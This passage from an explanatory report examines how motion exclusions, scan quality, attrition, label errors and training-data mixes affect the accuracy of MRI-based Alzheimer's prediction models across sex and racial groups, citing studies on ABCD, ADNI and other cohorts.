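Head motion causes much larger measured losses than implants, especially in functional MRI. A functional scan is a series of images, or frames, and ABCD's scanners take one every 0.8 seconds. When the head moves, signals in different parts of the brain change at the same time, which software can misclassify as functional connectivity.

Software measures motion by comparing the head's position in each frame with its position in the frame before. It records movement in three directions and rotation around three axes, then adds the sizes of all six changes to get the framewise displacement. Researchers usually convert rotation into millimetres by treating the head as a sphere with a radius of 50 mm. If the head slides 0.05 mm upwards and 0.03 mm to the left while turning by 0.1 degrees, the turn counts as about 0.09 mm and the framewise displacement is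 about 0.17 mm.

Researchers use these values in two ways. Some exclude everyone whose average displacement over the whole scan is above a cut-off, such as 0.2 mm. Others delete only the frames above the cut-off, which is called scrubbing, and then exclude anyone with too few frames left. ABCD recommends the second method, with a minimum of 375 good frames, or five minutes of data, from a maximum of 20 minutes of scanning. Two papers with the same 0.2 mm cut-off can therefore exclude very different numbers of people.

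### What a motion cut-off does to a sample

In *Increasing the representation of minoritized youth for inclusive and reproducible brain-behavior associations*, Ramduny, Uddin and colleagues (2024) tested a cut-off of the first kind on 5,733 ABCD children. Half of the White children had an average displacement above 0.16 mm, compared with 0.19 mm for Hispanic and 0.20 mm for Black children. These differences are small, but a cut-off of 0.20 mm excludes about half of the Black children and a smaller share of the White and Hispanic children. The first row of the table is estimated from the approximate make-up of the whole ABCD cohort.

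| Stage | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in ABCD (estimate) | 6,170 | 1,780 | 2,370 |
| Had complete data and passed ABCD's quality checks | 3,676 | 810 | 1,247 |
| Average displacement below 0.20 mm | 2,266 | 410 | 666 |
| Kept by motion-ordering instead of the cut-off | 3,675 | 810 | 1,247 |

The cut-off removed 38 per cent of the White children, 47 per cent of the Hispanic children and 49 per cent of the Black children. Because it removed so many children from every group, the Black share of the sample fell only from 14.1 to 12.3 per cent. The drop in the number of Black children was more serious, as only 410 remained of the almost 1,800 who had enrolled.

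Motion-ordering avoids most of this loss. Ramduny and colleagues first deleted every frame with a displacement above 0.20 mm, along with the frame before it and the two after it. They then ranked each child's remaining frames by motion and calculated functional connectivity from the 100 with the least. This works because a correlation between two regions does not depend on the order of the frames. In a second version, which they call bagging, they drew 100 frames at random from those 100, allowing repeats, calculated connectivity, and averaged the results over 500 such draws. Both methods kept every Black and Hispanic child and lost one White child.

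The drawback is that each child contributes only 80 seconds of data. Ramduny and colleagues checked whether that was enough by measuring how strongly a single brain connection correlated with the children's cognitive scores. With all the Black children included, the average correlation was 0.071 after motion-ordering and 0.076 with the standard method. The close match is encouraging, but it does not prove that the data are free of motion artefacts, because data from the standard method could contain them too. Among the low-motion Black children alone, the correlation after motion-ordering was 0.13. The drop to 0.071 could mean that the restless children's data are noisier, or that the link is weaker in a more complete sample.

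Ramduny and colleagues did not train a predictive model, so their study does not show whether including the extra children would make one more accurate. Motion-ordering also needs a fairly long scan. With only one five-minute run, they lost 2.9 per cent of the White children, 4.4 per cent of the Hispanic children and 5.8 per cent of the Black children.

The table also shows a larger problem, which motion-ordering cannot fix. The requirement for complete data and the earlier quality checks had already reduced the sample to about 60 per cent of the White children in the cohort, 53 per cent of the Hispanic children and 45 per cent of the Black children. Ramduny and colleagues report that they retained more than 99 per cent of the children, but that is a percentage of this reduced sample.

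### Exclusions before the motion cut-off

Peverill and colleagues examined these earlier losses in the ABCD Community Collection, a version of the ABCD data that many researchers download. About 19 per cent of the children had no usable functional data before a motion cut-off was applied, because scanner operators had marked too many images as unusable or the processing software had failed. The odds of exclusion (the number excluded divided by the number kept) were already 1.85 times as high for Black children as for White children. Scrubbing at 0.2 mm raised the total loss to 28 per cent, but the odds ratio only to 1.89.

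Family background mattered at least as much. At the same cut-off, the odds of being excluded were 2.5 times as high for children whose parents had not finished high school as for children with a college-educated parent. The odds were 1.9 times as high for children from households with incomes below $25,000 as for those from households earning $100,000 to $200,000, and 1.24 times as high for boys as for girls.

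When Peverill and colleagues accounted for where each child was scanned, only the racial difference for Asian children remained. Some sites had lost up to 76 per cent of their participants before motion correction, and several of the sites with heavy losses had many children from minority groups. Part of the racial gap in this version of the data may therefore come from problems with particular sites' files, which a data team might be able to repair without rescanning anyone.

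ABCD's recommended list excludes 39 per cent of the boys with very low cognitive scores, compared with 18 per cent of the other children. A model trained on this list to predict cognitive scores therefore has fewer low scores to learn from.

Losses on this scale are normal in published work. *Brain-wide functional connectivity patterns support general cognitive ability* started with 11,875 ABCD children and used 5,937 of them in its main predictive model. A further analysis included only the 2,847 children whose average head displacement was below 0.2 mm, less than a quarter of the cohort.

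### The cost of keeping poor scans

Low-quality scans can bias brain measurements, so keeping everyone is not a simple fix for samples that exclusion would make less representative. The strongest evidence for this comes from structural MRI. *Addressing artifactual bias in large, automated MRI analyses of brain development* (2025), published in Nature Neuroscience, describes a visual inspection of 11,263 T1-weighted scans from ABCD. More than half (55.1 per cent) were of less than ideal quality, which biased measurements of the thickness and surface area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

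*Uncovering and mitigating bias in large, automated MRI analyses of brain development* (Elyounssi, Kunitoki and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. After setting aside scans with large cysts or processing errors, one trained person rated the remaining 10,295 from 1 (needing little correction) to 4 (unusable). In lower-quality scans, the cortex generally appeared thinner and its surface larger. ABCD's automatic check had rejected only 325 of the 10,295 scans and had passed about half of the 219 the rater judged unusable.

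A larger sample did not cancel out these errors, because most of them were in the same direction. The Transmitter's *Poor image quality introduces systematic bias into large neuroimaging datasets* describes a test of the link between brain volume and aggressive or rule-breaking behaviour. In the 4,600 best scans, the link was statistically significant in three brain regions. Adding the scans with a rating of 2 raised the number to 21, and including all the scans raised it to 43. In nine of the new regions the effect size stayed stable, so the effects there were probably real but undetectable in the smaller sample. In others the effect grew as poorer scans were added, which suggests an artefact.

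This matters for under-represented groups because poor scans are more common in some groups than in others. In Elyounssi and colleagues' study, the children with better scans were slightly older, were more often girls and had fewer behavioural problems. If one group moves more than another during scans, keeping all its scans could make its members' cortex look thinner than it is. Alzheimer's disease also thins the cortex, so a diagnostic model could wrongly classify a healthy 80-year-old who moved during the scan as having the disease. The error measured in children may not be the same size in old age, but Elyounssi and colleagues warn that their findings have implications for very old people and for people with neurological disorders, who also move more.

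These results are compatible with those of Ramduny and colleagues, because movement affects the two kinds of scan differently. A functional scan contains hundreds of frames, so researchers can delete the bad ones and keep the person in the dataset. A T1 scan is a single image, and movement can damage all of it. The available repairs are only partial. Researchers can adjust the analysis for the number of holes in the software's model of the cortical surface, which rises as image quality falls. This adjustment reduced the differences in cortical thickness between good and poor scans by 42 to 59 per cent. Researchers can also correct each scan by hand, which takes a skilled technician from half an hour to several days.

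### Returning for follow-up

A model that predicts whether mild cognitive impairment will turn into dementia has to be trained on people who come back for years, because the outcome of anyone who drops out is unknown. *Alterations in resting‐state functional connectivity relate to psychopathology trajectories during emerging adolescence* analysed 9,344 children from the ABCD study at the first visit and 8,034 three years later, a fall of 14 per cent. It does not break this loss down by race or income, but the losses probably differ between groups, because the obstacles that keep people from a first visit, such as travel, work and illness, also apply to every later one.

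### From 1,000 invitations to a training set

To see how the losses combine, suppose a team invites 1,000 members of an existing cohort to a functional scan, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. Group A has the retention rates of White participants. Group B has the retention rate of minority ethnic groups as a whole in the first step and the rates of Black participants in later steps.

The rates come from different populations, so the result is not a forecast for any real study. The first step uses UK Biobank's adults, on the assumption that its invitations matched the cohort's ethnic mix. The next two use the ABCD children in the study by Ramduny and colleagues. The last step applies ABCD's overall 14 per cent loss to both groups because separate figures were not available.

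| Step | Group A: rate | Group A: people left | Group B: rate | Group B: people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | – | 500 | – | 500 |
| Agree, attend and have a scan | 22.4% | 112 | 12.5% | 63 |
| Have complete data and pass first checks | 60% | 67 | 45% | 28 |
| Pass the motion cut-off | 62% | 42 | 51% | 14 |
| Return for follow-up | 86% | 36 | 86% | 12 |

Group B receives half of the invitations but makes up only a quarter of the training set. If the team replaced the motion cut-off with motion-ordering and lost nobody at that step, the training set would contain 58 people from group A and 24 from group B. That would double group B's numbers but raise its share only from 25 to 29 per cent, because most of the imbalance arises before the motion cut-off.

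## Why small numbers can lower accuracy, and when they do not

A model trained on 36 people from group A and 12 from group B will not necessarily be less accurate for group B. If the disease changes the brain in the same way in both groups, every scan from group A also improves the predictions for group B. If the changes differ, a single model may be unable to fit both groups well, and it will then fit the larger group better. A performance gap can also have causes unrelated to group size. A small test set can hide a real gap or suggest one that does not exist.

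### Training on an average

During training, a program gives each of the model's answers a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets further from the correct label. It then adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over everybody in the training set. If 95 per cent of those people belong to group A and 5 per cent to group B, then:

average loss = 0.95 × (average loss in group A) + 0.05 × (average loss in group B)

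When a dataset contains several groups, each group's loss counts toward the average in proportion to its share of the data. If group A is 19 times the size of group B, a change to the model that lowers group A's loss by 0.01 therefore reduces the average as long as it raises group B's loss by less than 0.19.

A flexible model, such as a large neural network, may be able to avoid this compromise by using one rule for group A and another for group B, but it still tends to learn group A's rule first. Each small training step goes in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest, and at the start group A largely determines that direction. Group B's errors become a large part of the total only once the model makes few mistakes in group A. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that progress is slow by then, because the steps shrink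 as the average loss approaches its minimum.

They also measured the delay, though not on brain scans. In one set of satellite images, 3 per cent were bluish, and a network needed 45 per cent more training to reach 90 per cent accuracy on those images than to reach it overall. In another test, they removed 99 per cent of the photographs in one of ten categories. Seven networks then needed between 145 and 450 per cent more training to catch up on that category, and the two largest networks needed the least.

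A team that stops training when overall accuracy looks good may therefore stop too early for group B. But training for longer does not reliably fix this. Bachoc and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on the training images, and a network that processes the same 12 brains often enough can memorise them without getting better at classifying new ones.

### A worked example with two slopes

Suppose a model predicts a memory score from the volume of the hippocampus, using one straight line for everyone. Groups A and B have the same average volume, and people with that volume have the same average memory score in both groups. Volume is measured in standard deviations, so its variance is 1 in each group. Memory rises by 1 point for each standard deviation of volume in group A, but by only 0.5 points in group B.

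Since volume has the same average and spread in both groups, the best-fitting slope is the average of the two true slopes, weighted by the groups' shares. With 95 per cent of the data from group A and 5 per cent from group B, it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. Using this slope for both groups increases each group's squared error by the square of the difference between the fitted slope and the group's true slope. The increase is 0.025² for group A and 0.475² for group B.

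| True slopes | Weights of A and B in training | Fitted slope | Error added in A | Error added in B | Average in a population that is 95% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 95% and 5% | 0.975 | 0.0006 | 0.226 | 0.012 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 50% and 50% | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 and 1 | Any | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving the two groups equal weight removes the gap between them. It cuts the added error in group B by almost three quarters, but makes it 100 times as large in group A and raises the population average fivefold. If the true slopes are equal, each group's share of the data does not affect the fitted slope. Random error in the estimate then depends on the total number of people, not on which group they come from.

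A model that uses group membership could avoid the compromise by fitting a separate slope for each group, but group B's slope would then depend only on group B's members. If memory scores vary around the true line with a variance of 1, estimating a slope from n people adds a squared error of roughly 1/n. With 50 people from group B, this error is about 0.02, far below the shared slope's 0.226. With only four people, it is at least 0.25, so the shared slope, which is based mostly on group A, would be more accurate. A model with 20 brain measurements must estimate 20 slopes, and the error from 50 people would be at least 0.4.

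*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) divides a group's expected squared error into three parts. Bias is the error from a systematically wrong rule, such as the slope of 0.975 for group B in this example. Variance is the error from having too few people to estimate the rule precisely. Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the scan does not contain enough information. Under-representation can increase bias and variance, but it does not affect irreducible error.

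### How much a group needs its own scans

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, approximate the error in a group with a formula:

error in group ≈ a / (number from that group)^p + b / (total number)^q + c

Researchers estimate a, b, c, p and q by training models on datasets of different sizes and mixes. The term with a falls only when the group supplies more data, the term with b falls with more data from any group, and c is constant. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model reflects this, a is zero and the groups' shares of the data do not affect accuracy.

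Using photographs of skin lesions, Rolf and colleagues estimated that patients aged 55 and over benefited almost entirely from images of their own age group, while younger patients benefited from images of both groups. They warn against taking such estimates literally, because very different values can fit the same results.

The formula also implies that the best training set need not have the same proportions as the population. If a is the same in both groups and p is 1, doubling a group's scans halves this part of its error. Under these assumptions, when group B makes up 5 per cent of the population, the mix with the lowest average error has about 19 per cent of its scans from group B. An extra scan reduces error more in the group with fewer scans, and this outweighs the group's small share of the population.

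Group size alone is a poor guide to whether extra scans will help. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) adapted models using training sets of equal size, varying one group's share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. For chest X-rays, accuracy in older patients was the same whether the set contained only older patients or none. For skin images, accuracy on pictures from one source was almost 10 per cent lower when the set included none from that source. Neither scarcity in the original training data nor poor initial accuracy consistently predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share.

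The best predictor was how differently the network represented the two groups' images internally, comparing patients with patients and healthy people with healthy people. How an image was taken generally separated the images more than sex, age or race did. In two large chest X-ray models, balancing the data by type of view or procedure raised average accuracy in the groups by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. Alloula and colleagues did not test brain scans, and they caution that a result for white and non-white patients may not apply to narrower ethnic groups.

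### Differences in scans, disease frequency and their relation

Here x is the scan and y is the diagnosis. A distribution shift can change p(x), the mix of scans; p(y), how common the disease is; or p(y|x), the chance that a person with a given scan has the disease.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives an example of a shift in p(x), the distribution of images. Researchers train a model to outline brain tumours on sharp images from a 3-tesla scanner, mostly of older patients. A hospital then uses the model with an ordinary 1.5-tesla scanner on patients of other ages, whose brains differ in size and appearance. A change in p(x) alone need not cause errors, because the correct answer for any image stays the same.

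The risk depends partly on the model. If a brain region shrinks slowly in middle age and faster in old age, a straight line fitted mainly to 50-year-olds will be badly wrong at 85. A curve could be right at both ages if the data include some 85-year-olds. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, found a similar pattern when they predicted whether UK Biobank participants smoked. When tested on older people, models trained on younger people did worse than models trained on older people, but a flexible model outperformed a linear one whichever group they were trained on.

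Age can also shift p(y), because Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people. Suppose half the people in a training set have the disease, and a score of 0.9 correctly means a 90 per cent chance of having it, or odds of 9 to 1. If the model then scores a younger group in which a quarter have the disease, and it looks the same on their scans, the odds for a score of 0.9 fall to 3 to 1, a 75 per cent chance. Calibration gets worse, but the AUC does not change, because patients still score higher than healthy people just as often. As Dockès and colleagues explain, a team that knows the true frequency of the disease in the new group can correct the scores with this calculation, without retraining the model.

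A change in disease frequency thus alters p(y|x) too, but in a predictable way. Concept shift, in which the rule connecting scans to diagnoses changes, is harder to handle. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes it as the most severe form of distribution shift. ADNI's original criteria show how it could happen, because their memory cut-off depended on education. A clinic that used one cut-off for everybody would diagnose some people differently than ADNI would, even if their scans and memory scores were the same. Castro and colleagues see no clear general solution to such differences, and suggest that researchers may have to relabel some of the data.

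The cause of a pattern in a dataset is not always clear from the data alone. If patients in group B have smaller hippocampi than patients in group A, the disease may affect them differently, or their doctors may have referred them later. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers need outside knowledge to decide between such explanations. The distinction matters because a model should use a lasting biological difference but should not depend on a referral policy that another hospital may not share.

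### Labels that are wrong more often in one group

More scans cannot correct a diagnosis that clinicians systematically get wrong. Suppose that people with a certain kind of scan have a 60 per cent chance of Alzheimer's disease in both groups, but clinicians miss a quarter of the patients in group B. Only 45 per cent of people in group B with that kind of scan will then be labelled as having the disease. A model that can distinguish the groups will learn this figure and, at a threshold of 50 per cent, miss those who have the disease. More scans labelled by the same clinicians would only make the model's estimate more precise.

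If the model cannot distinguish the groups, it learns a weighted average. With group B at 5 per cent of the training set, this is 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 45, or about 59 per cent, which is nearly right for everybody. Being able to distinguish the groups therefore helps when the true slopes differ but hurts when one group's labels are wrong.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested this with images of skin, eyes and chests. In 11 comparisons, they relabelled 25 per cent of the patients in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered data and tested them against the original labels. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy where a network could identify the group from the image with an AUC below 0.9. Where the group was easier to identify, it tended to lose more accuracy. Models trained on brain scans are probably among the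 more vulnerable, because the networks of Achara and colleagues identified sex and race with high accuracy.

Errors in the test labels can also distort the measured gap. If a model correctly diagnoses 90 per cent of people in both groups, but random mistakes affect 5 per cent of the labels in group A and 20 per cent in group B, its measured accuracy will be 86 per cent in group A and 74 per cent in group B. Systematic mistakes can instead hide a gap, because a model that reproduces them is scored as correct. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) found that label errors in either the training or the test data affected measures of group differences, particularly for minority groups.

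### Disease that is harder to see in one group

Even with perfect labels and unlimited scans, a disease may be harder to detect in one group. Suppose a model relies on hippocampal volume, which follows a bell curve with the same spread in patients and healthy people. If patients aged 65 average 1.5 standard deviations below healthy people of the same age, the best possible AUC is 0.86. If ordinary ageing and other illnesses reduce that difference to 0.75 standard deviations among 85-year-olds, the best possible AUC falls to 0.70. A smaller difference of this kind could help explain the lower AUC for people over 80 in the study by Wang and colleagues.

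Patients scanned at an earlier stage of disease and groups with poorer images present the same problem. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) reports that more representative datasets rarely produced fairer classifiers, and that extra data from the group that is harder to classify may not overcome a large difference in difficulty. If scans relate to disease in the same way in both groups but one group's data are noisier, adding the other group's scans may even improve accuracy for the noisier group more than adding its own.

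A model may be less accurate for one group because that group's images carry less information about the disease. Researchers can check for this by training a model only on that group. Petersen and colleagues cite a chest X-ray study in which models trained only on women were still less accurate for women than for men on some diseases. The remedy in such cases is to add better information, such as a PET scan for amyloid in addition to the MRI. Petersen and colleagues warn that forcing error rates to be equal would make the model worse for the group in which the disease is easier to detect.

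### How precisely a small group's accuracy can be known

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in a small group. If a model correctly diagnoses 90 per cent of most patients but only 70 per cent of a group that makes up one patient in twenty, its overall accuracy is 89 per cent, just one point lower than if the group were diagnosed as accurately as everyone else.

Reporting results for the group separately solves this problem but leaves a large margin of error. Suppose a model detects the disease in 14 of 17 patients from group B, a sensitivity of 82 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 59 to 94 per cent by Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples, and 57 to 96 per cent by a more cautious method.

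If the same model detects 92 of 100 patients in group A, the difference of about 10 points is not statistically significant. That does not show that the model works equally well for both groups, because the interval for the difference runs from group B doing 4 points better to group B doing 33 points worse. If the true sensitivities were 90 per cent in group A and 80 per cent in group B, a test with 17 patients from group B would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time, even if researchers knew group A's sensitivity exactly.

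The number of patients needed for a useful comparison depends on the smallest gap that matters. The table gives the number needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap at the usual significance threshold.

| True sensitivity in group A | True sensitivity in group B | Patients needed from each group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 62 |
| 90% | 80% | 199 |
| 90% | 85% | 686 |

These totals include only people with the disease, and they far exceed the 14 or so Black participants with dementia in ADNI's earlier phases. Adding patients from group A would help, but even with an unlimited number of them, detecting the 10-point gap would take about 100 patients from group B.

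To show that a model is almost equally accurate in two groups, researchers need a different test. They choose the largest difference they would accept, such as 5 percentage points, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. If the true sensitivity is 90 per cent in both groups, they need about 760 patients from each to have an 80 per cent chance of passing this test with a 5-point margin, or about 190 with a 10-point margin.

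### Error and correlation can disagree

When a model predicts a score rather than a diagnosis, researchers commonly judge it either by how far its predictions are from the true scores or by how strongly the two correlate. These measures can give conflicting results. If a model overestimates everybody in group B by exactly 5 points, the correlation in that group is perfect even though every prediction is wrong.

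The spread of scores within each group also affects measured accuracy. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 in group A and 15 in group B, and a model that is well calibrated in both groups makes errors with a standard deviation of 8 in group A and 10 in group B. Group B has larger errors but a higher correlation between predicted and true scores, 0.75 compared with 0.60. A reviewer of *Supervised Domain Adaptation Mitigates Cross-Ethnicity Prediction Error in Neuroimaging-Based Cognitive Prediction* cites a real example from Li and colleagues, in which predictions of aggression correlated better with true scores in African Americans but had smaller squared errors in White Americans. If a paper reports only one of these measures, the choice of measure can therefore determine which group the model appears to predict better.

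## Experiments on the sex and race mix in Alzheimer's training data

Statistical reasoning can show when a shortage of women or Black participants would lower a model's accuracy for them, but not whether this happens in Alzheimer's disease. To find out, researchers have retrained the same model on different mixes of people. They have also deliberately linked sex or race to diagnosis in the training data to see whether a network uses a patient's group to predict the diagnosis. The results for sex do not fit the expectation that a model is more accurate for whichever group is larger.

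### Changing the share of women

*Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (Petersen, Feragen and colleagues, 2022) came close to the ideal design. It used one T1 scan from each of 983 ADNI participants who either had dementia or were healthy. The test set contained 100 people, with 25 men and 25 women in each diagnostic category. Training sets were drawn from the rest, and women made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of each. Every training set had 379 people, 34 per cent of them with dementia. The number of women with dementia probably limited the size of these sets. ADNI had 154, and setting aside 25 for testing left 129, just enough for an all-female training set of 379.

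The team repeated this with five different test sets and compared two kinds of model. The first, logistic regression, multiplies a few measurements by fixed weights and converts the total into a probability. This model used only age, the volume inside the skull, and the volumes of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. The second, a convolutional neural network, used the whole image. It was tiny by today's standards, with 337,000 adjustable settings, but each network took about twelve hours to train, so the team trained 50 networks, compared with 125 regressions.

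The sex mix had no detectable effect on the regression. This is what one would expect from the earlier example with two slopes if these volumes relate to dementia in much the same way in both sexes. The regression had a higher AUC for women than for men overall, and it outperformed the network on average.

The network tended to improve for both sexes as the share of women rose. Petersen and colleagues tested eight such trends, and three were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. All three came from a harder task, distinguishing people whose MCI turned into dementia within five years from people whose MCI did not. No trend was significant on the task the network was trained for, distinguishing people with dementia from healthy people. The tests also treated the 50 networks as independent, although many were trained on the same people and all were tested on the same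 514 people with MCI. The evidence that adding women helps men is therefore weaker than the p-values (0.005 to 0.02) suggest.

The study's more convincing result is that it did not find the usual pattern. It followed the design of a chest X-ray experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues, in which accuracy consistently fell for whichever sex was scarce in the training data. Petersen and colleagues suggest that women may be diagnosed with Alzheimer's when they have less brain damage than men, so a network trained on their scans learns to recognise subtler signs. That could explain the improvement on mild cognitive impairment (MCI). But if the disease is subtler in women, it should also be harder to detect in them, yet the models generally did better for women.

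When the team varied age instead of sex, the results were closer to the usual expectation. Adding younger people improved performance for younger people and tended to worsen it for older ones, though most of these trends were not significant. The software that prepared the images relied on reference brains from both sexes, so even a model trained only on men indirectly used some information about women, which could hide an effect of sex.

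A larger experiment also found that age matters more than sex, though for a different kind of model, called a normative model. It learns from healthy people what range of brain measurements is normal at a given age, then scores how far a new person falls outside that range. In *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling*, Elleaume, Hebling Vieira and colleagues (2026) built normative models from OASIS-3 using reference groups of different sizes and mixes, with ratios of women to men from 10:1 to 1:10. Either extreme raised the error in people's scores by less than 0.1 on a standardised scale, whereas including too many younger people raised it by about 1.0. A reference group that was too young also made the models classify too many brain regions as abnormal, especially in people with Alzheimer's disease. The results were similar in AIBL,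 an Australian cohort.

Errors tended to be slightly smaller for the sex that was more common in the reference group. The experiment varied only the healthy reference group, so it does not replicate the one by Petersen and colleagues. When Elleaume and colleagues trained a separate classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from the scores, a reference group of about 15 people was enough for an AUC similar to the 0.86 they obtained with the full group. A poor reference group can thus distort individual scores without much affecting how well those scores separate patients from healthy people.

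### A gap despite equal numbers of men and women

If sex differences in accuracy came mainly from a shortage of women in the training data, training on equal numbers of men and women should remove them. Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, tested this with ADNI participants. They randomly dropped people until every five-year age band contained equal numbers of men and women with each diagnosis. Each sex then had 153 healthy people and 63 with dementia. They did this random selection ten times, each time dividing the sample into training, validation and test sets, and trained five convolutional networks on each division.

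| Average over 50 networks | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83.8% | 71.1% |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 87.0% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the two) | 87.6% | 79.1% |
| AUC | 0.950 | 0.862 |

The reported p-value for the gap in balanced accuracy is about 0.000002, but this makes the result look more certain than it is. Each test set contained only 18 patients, about nine of each sex, and the 50 networks were repeatedly tested on many of the same people. A rough calculation based on 63 patients and 153 healthy people of each sex gives the gap a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 16.5 percentage points. The networks probably performed better for women, but the size of the gap is unclear.

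Klingenberg and colleagues checked several explanations. The men with dementia did not have milder symptoms. They averaged 22.8 on the Mini-Mental State Examination and the women averaged 22.9, and the two groups also had almost the same scores on a standard rating of dementia severity. On a third test, the men did slightly worse in six of the ten samples, which should have made their disease easier to detect. A badly chosen threshold was not the cause either, because the AUC was also higher for women.

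The team then made heatmaps showing which voxels contributed most to a network's prediction. The average heatmaps for men and women looked alike, with the strongest signals in and around the hippocampus. But the importance of individual regions varied 10 to 30 per cent more among male patients than among female patients. This may be because Alzheimer's disease takes more varied forms in men, but the heatmaps could also vary more if the network's predictions are less certain for men.

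Other explanations remain untested. Men may tolerate more Alzheimer's damage before they have symptoms, so some of the men classed as healthy may have had brains that looked diseased. However, that would mainly cause false alarms, and the larger gap was in missed patients. The team had also excluded healthy volunteers who later developed MCI or dementia, which should have removed some men with hidden disease. More of the men may instead have had dementia caused by damaged blood vessels, which could look different on a scan and would explain missed patients more directly. Measuring amyloid could help distinguish these explanations.

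Biological differences between the sexes are plausible in general. Massoumzadeh, Powles and colleagues (2026), in *Sex differences in Alzheimer’s disease*, reviewed 120 imaging studies, of which 108 reported a sex difference. But the review included only studies that had analysed sex as a predictor, and researchers may be more likely to publish such an analysis when it finds something. The review also does not show which difference, if any, made the networks less accurate for men. The experiments by Petersen and Klingenberg both used ADNI, so their results are not independent evidence that Alzheimer's disease is easier to detect in women.

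### Training on one racial or ethnic group at a time

ADNI's earlier phases included too few Black people with dementia to repeat the sex experiment for race. In *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification*, Ho, Charisis and colleagues (2026) used NACC and a related collection, SCAN, where they found 142 Hispanic people with dementia and usable data. They built a sample with 142 patients and 142 cognitively normal people from each of three groups: Hispanic, non-Hispanic Black and non-Hispanic White. The groups had similar ages and identical proportions of women.

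Models trained on a single racial or ethnic group had their highest balanced accuracy in that group: 83.1 per cent for White participants, 80.8 per cent for Black participants and 83.7 per cent for Hispanic participants. This matched expectations, unlike the results for sex.

Balanced training did not remove the gaps in missed diagnoses. When the models were trained on White participants alone, the share of patients they missed was 14.7 percentage points higher for Black patients and 14.9 points higher for Hispanic patients than for White patients. When they were trained on all three groups equally, the gaps were 16.2 and 13.0 points. The number of different patients is a better guide to the uncertainty than the 100 times Ho and colleagues repeated the training. On cautious assumptions, 142 patients per group give a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so both gaps are probably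 real but could be much smaller or larger.

The decision threshold may explain some of the difference. Models trained only on Black participants still missed a larger share of Black patients than of White patients, by 9.1 percentage points. They were more accurate for Black participants overall because their false alarm rate was about 20 percentage points lower among healthy Black people than among healthy White people. These models were therefore more likely to flag a White person, whether or not that person was ill. Setting a separate threshold for each group would change the balance between missed patients and false alarms, and comparing the groups' AUCs would show how much of the gap does not depend on the threshold.

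The matching also left out important differences. In the larger NACC and SCAN sample, Hispanic patients averaged 11.8 years of education, compared with 15.7 for White patients, and scored almost three points lower on the Mini-Mental State Examination. Lower scores usually mean more advanced disease, which should be easier to see. But education and language also affect the scores, so some Hispanic patients may have had less brain damage than their scores suggested. Education is a less likely explanation for Black patients, who averaged 15.2 years.

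### Predicting sex and race from a scan

These experiments measure accuracy but do not show whether a model used a patient's sex or race as a clue to the diagnosis. That would be shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. A network that receives only an image can take this shortcut only if the image contains information about the patient's sex or race.

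Researchers first showed that models can predict race from images of parts of the body other than the brain. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' recorded race from chest X-rays. Within groups of patients with similar body mass index, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99. A model given only body mass index had an AUC of 0.55, so differences in build could not explain the result. *To which reference class do you belong?* (2024) reports that a classifier could predict self-reported race well above chance from normative scores of brain structure in HCP and UK Biobank, even when the normative model had already adjusted for race.

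Achara and colleagues used the images themselves to test how well networks could identify a person's sex and race. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members that a network finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are right. A perfect score is 1. In ADNI, two types of network scored between 0.87 and 0.93 for men and women. For race, the scores were 0.98 for White people but only 0.77 and 0.81 for Black people.

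The ADNI race test included 132 White people and 17 Black people. A network that labelled everyone White would therefore have an F1 score of 0.94 for White people and zero for Black people. This makes the scores for Black people more informative, but each person makes up 6 per cent of that group. The finding is more secure because scores for Black people were between 0.84 and 0.93 in OASIS-3 and HCP, whose test sets contained 39 and 33 Black people.

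### Anatomy or the scanner

A network could identify a group from the shape of the brain, or from differences in brightness that depend on the scanner. For example, if one hospital scanned most of the Black volunteers, a network could predict race fairly well by recognising that hospital's scanner. The two explanations need different remedies, because making images from different scanners look alike would remove only the differences caused by the scanner.

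Avci and colleagues tried to separate anatomy from contrast. One program turned each scan into an image that kept the brain's structure but suppressed the effects of scanner settings. Another program, trained to match images to their recorded scanner settings, summarised the contrast of each scan as 512 numbers. The team then trained models to predict sex and race from the original image, the anatomy or the contrast. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the share of people classified correctly in each group, averaged across groups. Guessing gives 0.50.

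| Training data → test data | Sex: original | Sex: anatomy | Sex: contrast | Race: original | Race: anatomy | Race: contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
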